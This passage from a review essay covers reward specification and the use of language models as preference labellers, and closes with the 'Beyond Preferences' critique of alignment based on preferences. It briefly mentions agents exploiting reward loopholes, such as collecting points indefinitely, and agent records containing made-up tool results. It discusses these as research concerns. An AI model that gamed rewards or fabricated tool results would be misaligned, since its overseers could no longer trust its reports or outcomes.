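| Predict the behaviour | 93% | 91% |

Rani and colleagues had expected goals to be easier, but people often listed intermediate facts as part of the goal. For example, they included the robot holding the suitcase, although the robot puts it down before the end. People made this mistake of treating means as ends even though no fitting routine was involved. It did less harm in the reward format, because a reward can include points for intermediate steps.

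Rani and colleagues note that their agents couldn't get stuck in loops, so no agent could collect points forever by holding the suitcase. In a task where an agent could keep collecting points, for example by standing on a ladder, some of the rewards they counted as correct might have failed.

Writing rewards also took more effort than writing goals. In the main study, people took an average of 149 seconds to write a reward and 82 seconds to write a goal. They rated their workload at 12.7 out of 20 for rewards and 9.4 for goals, and most of them preferred goals.

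Each task had only six or seven facts and four or five actions, and nothing happened at random, but more than half of the rewards in the main study were still wrong. This gives some support to asking for preferences instead. The prediction result is more useful for checking a reward than for writing one. If people can usually tell what a small table of points will lead to, an official could look over five fitted weights and notice that infections count twice. But choosing among three videos is much easier than foreseeing a loophole, so such a check would catch only the more obvious mistakes.

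### Language models that miscount

A language model can apply a written criterion without tiring, but its labels are reliable only if it reads the options correctly. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) tests this on Darkroom, a game in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns 1 point for every step it spends on a goal square. The labeller gets the goal's position and a list of the squares visited in each of two runs, and picks the run with more points. It needs judgement only when neither run reaches the goal, in which case it picks the more promising one.

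Four of Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, labelled pairs poorly, mainly because they couldn't count how often the goal appeared in each list. Given the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 randomly chosen pairs correctly. In a sample answer, ChatGPT wrote a few lines of Python to count visits to the goal and found 68 in one run and 71 in the other, out of 100 steps each.

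Both model families are now old, so the result is little evidence of how well current models can count unaided. It does show that a labeller can understand the goal and still give wrong labels. The prompt here stated every rule, whereas the model in the Wordle test with swapped colours lacked one. Asking the model three times and taking the majority answer, as EARS does, removes only the errors that vary from one answer to the next.

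Code can do the counting before the language model sees anything. In *To Align Long, Plan Short* (Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model judges whether simulated students behave like a certain type of real student, over as many as 185 actions. It gets a table comparing the simulated student's statistics with those of real students, so it doesn't have to count actions. It then answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions and gives a reason for each answer. EARS also gives the labeller finished totals, instead of 5,760 glucose readings that it could miscount. This is an advantage of imagined trajectories over raw runs.

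Long inputs also cause errors in tasks other than counting. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how well models judge agents that use software tools. Each item has two complete records of an agent working on the same request, including messages, tool calls and results, and the judge has to pick the better one. The records run from 2 to 64 turns, averaging 10.6. The researchers tested models that score each record separately, models trained to compare two records, and general language models used as judges. All three kinds had substantial difficulty, and accuracy fell sharply on long records.

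The benchmark is deliberately hard, because the worse record in a pair often resembles the better one in length and style but contains a specific fault, such as a made-up tool result or a plan that ignores a changed requirement. Language models also supplied the reference labels, though people checked a sample of 291 pairs. Two people who labelled the same pairs agreed least on complex planning, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.71, compared with 0.86 on safety refusals. Some of the difficulty therefore arises because even people disagree about which record is better. Tool use also differs a lot from controlling traffic or insulin, so the size of the drop may be different in those tasks.

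A labeller can also decline to answer. In *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026), a language model assesses two stretches of traffic on each objective separately, then on how well they balance the objectives, and then picks one. If it isn't confident, the pair stays out of the data. This keeps guesses out of the fit, and EARS could do the same to guard against careless ties. But it can also discard pairs that the labeller finds almost equally good, which show more about how much of one harm the labeller would accept to avoid another than easy choices do. It would help to know whether the labeller found the options equal or couldn't judge them.

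### Whether preferences are the right thing to ask about

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are a poor basis for aligning AI with human values, even when the labels are accurate and follow the model that the fit assumes. A preference records which option someone picks but not why, so it loses much of what the person values. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale exists on which to trade one for the other, and then no single reward function can represent them. Rational choice theory also doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable to act on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align AI systems with standards that suit their role and that the people affected negotiate and agree on.

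Lockdowns illustrate the objection. An official who prefers the looser of two policies might be thinking of lost income or of a right to leave the house. Both reasons produce the same label and the same fitted weight, even though protecting the right might require a firm limit on lockdowns rather than a penalty for each day.

Someone who needs five weights for one simulator can accept most of this and still collect labels. The agent has to choose a stage every day, and any choice trades some illness against some restriction. Without labels, a programmer or a language model sets that trade-off by picking a constant. The weights only have to give acceptable decisions within the task, not represent anyone's values in general, and people can inspect and argue about them in a way that they can't with a neural network. Firm limits can go into the rules about which actions the agent may take rather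 than into the reward. The labeller can also answer on behalf of a role, using a policy that the affected groups have agreed on, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

This reply is convincing for landing a spacecraft in a game, where the weights affect little beyond the landing. It is weaker for a pandemic, where choosing who labels is a political decision and a refusal to compare two policies may be a deliberate answer. The usual procedures discard such refusals. The traffic study drops pairs on which its model has low confidence, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues excluded every "can't tell" from their human data. Weights fitted to the remaining labels will still set an exact trade-off between illness and lockdown, even if half the officials declined to make one.
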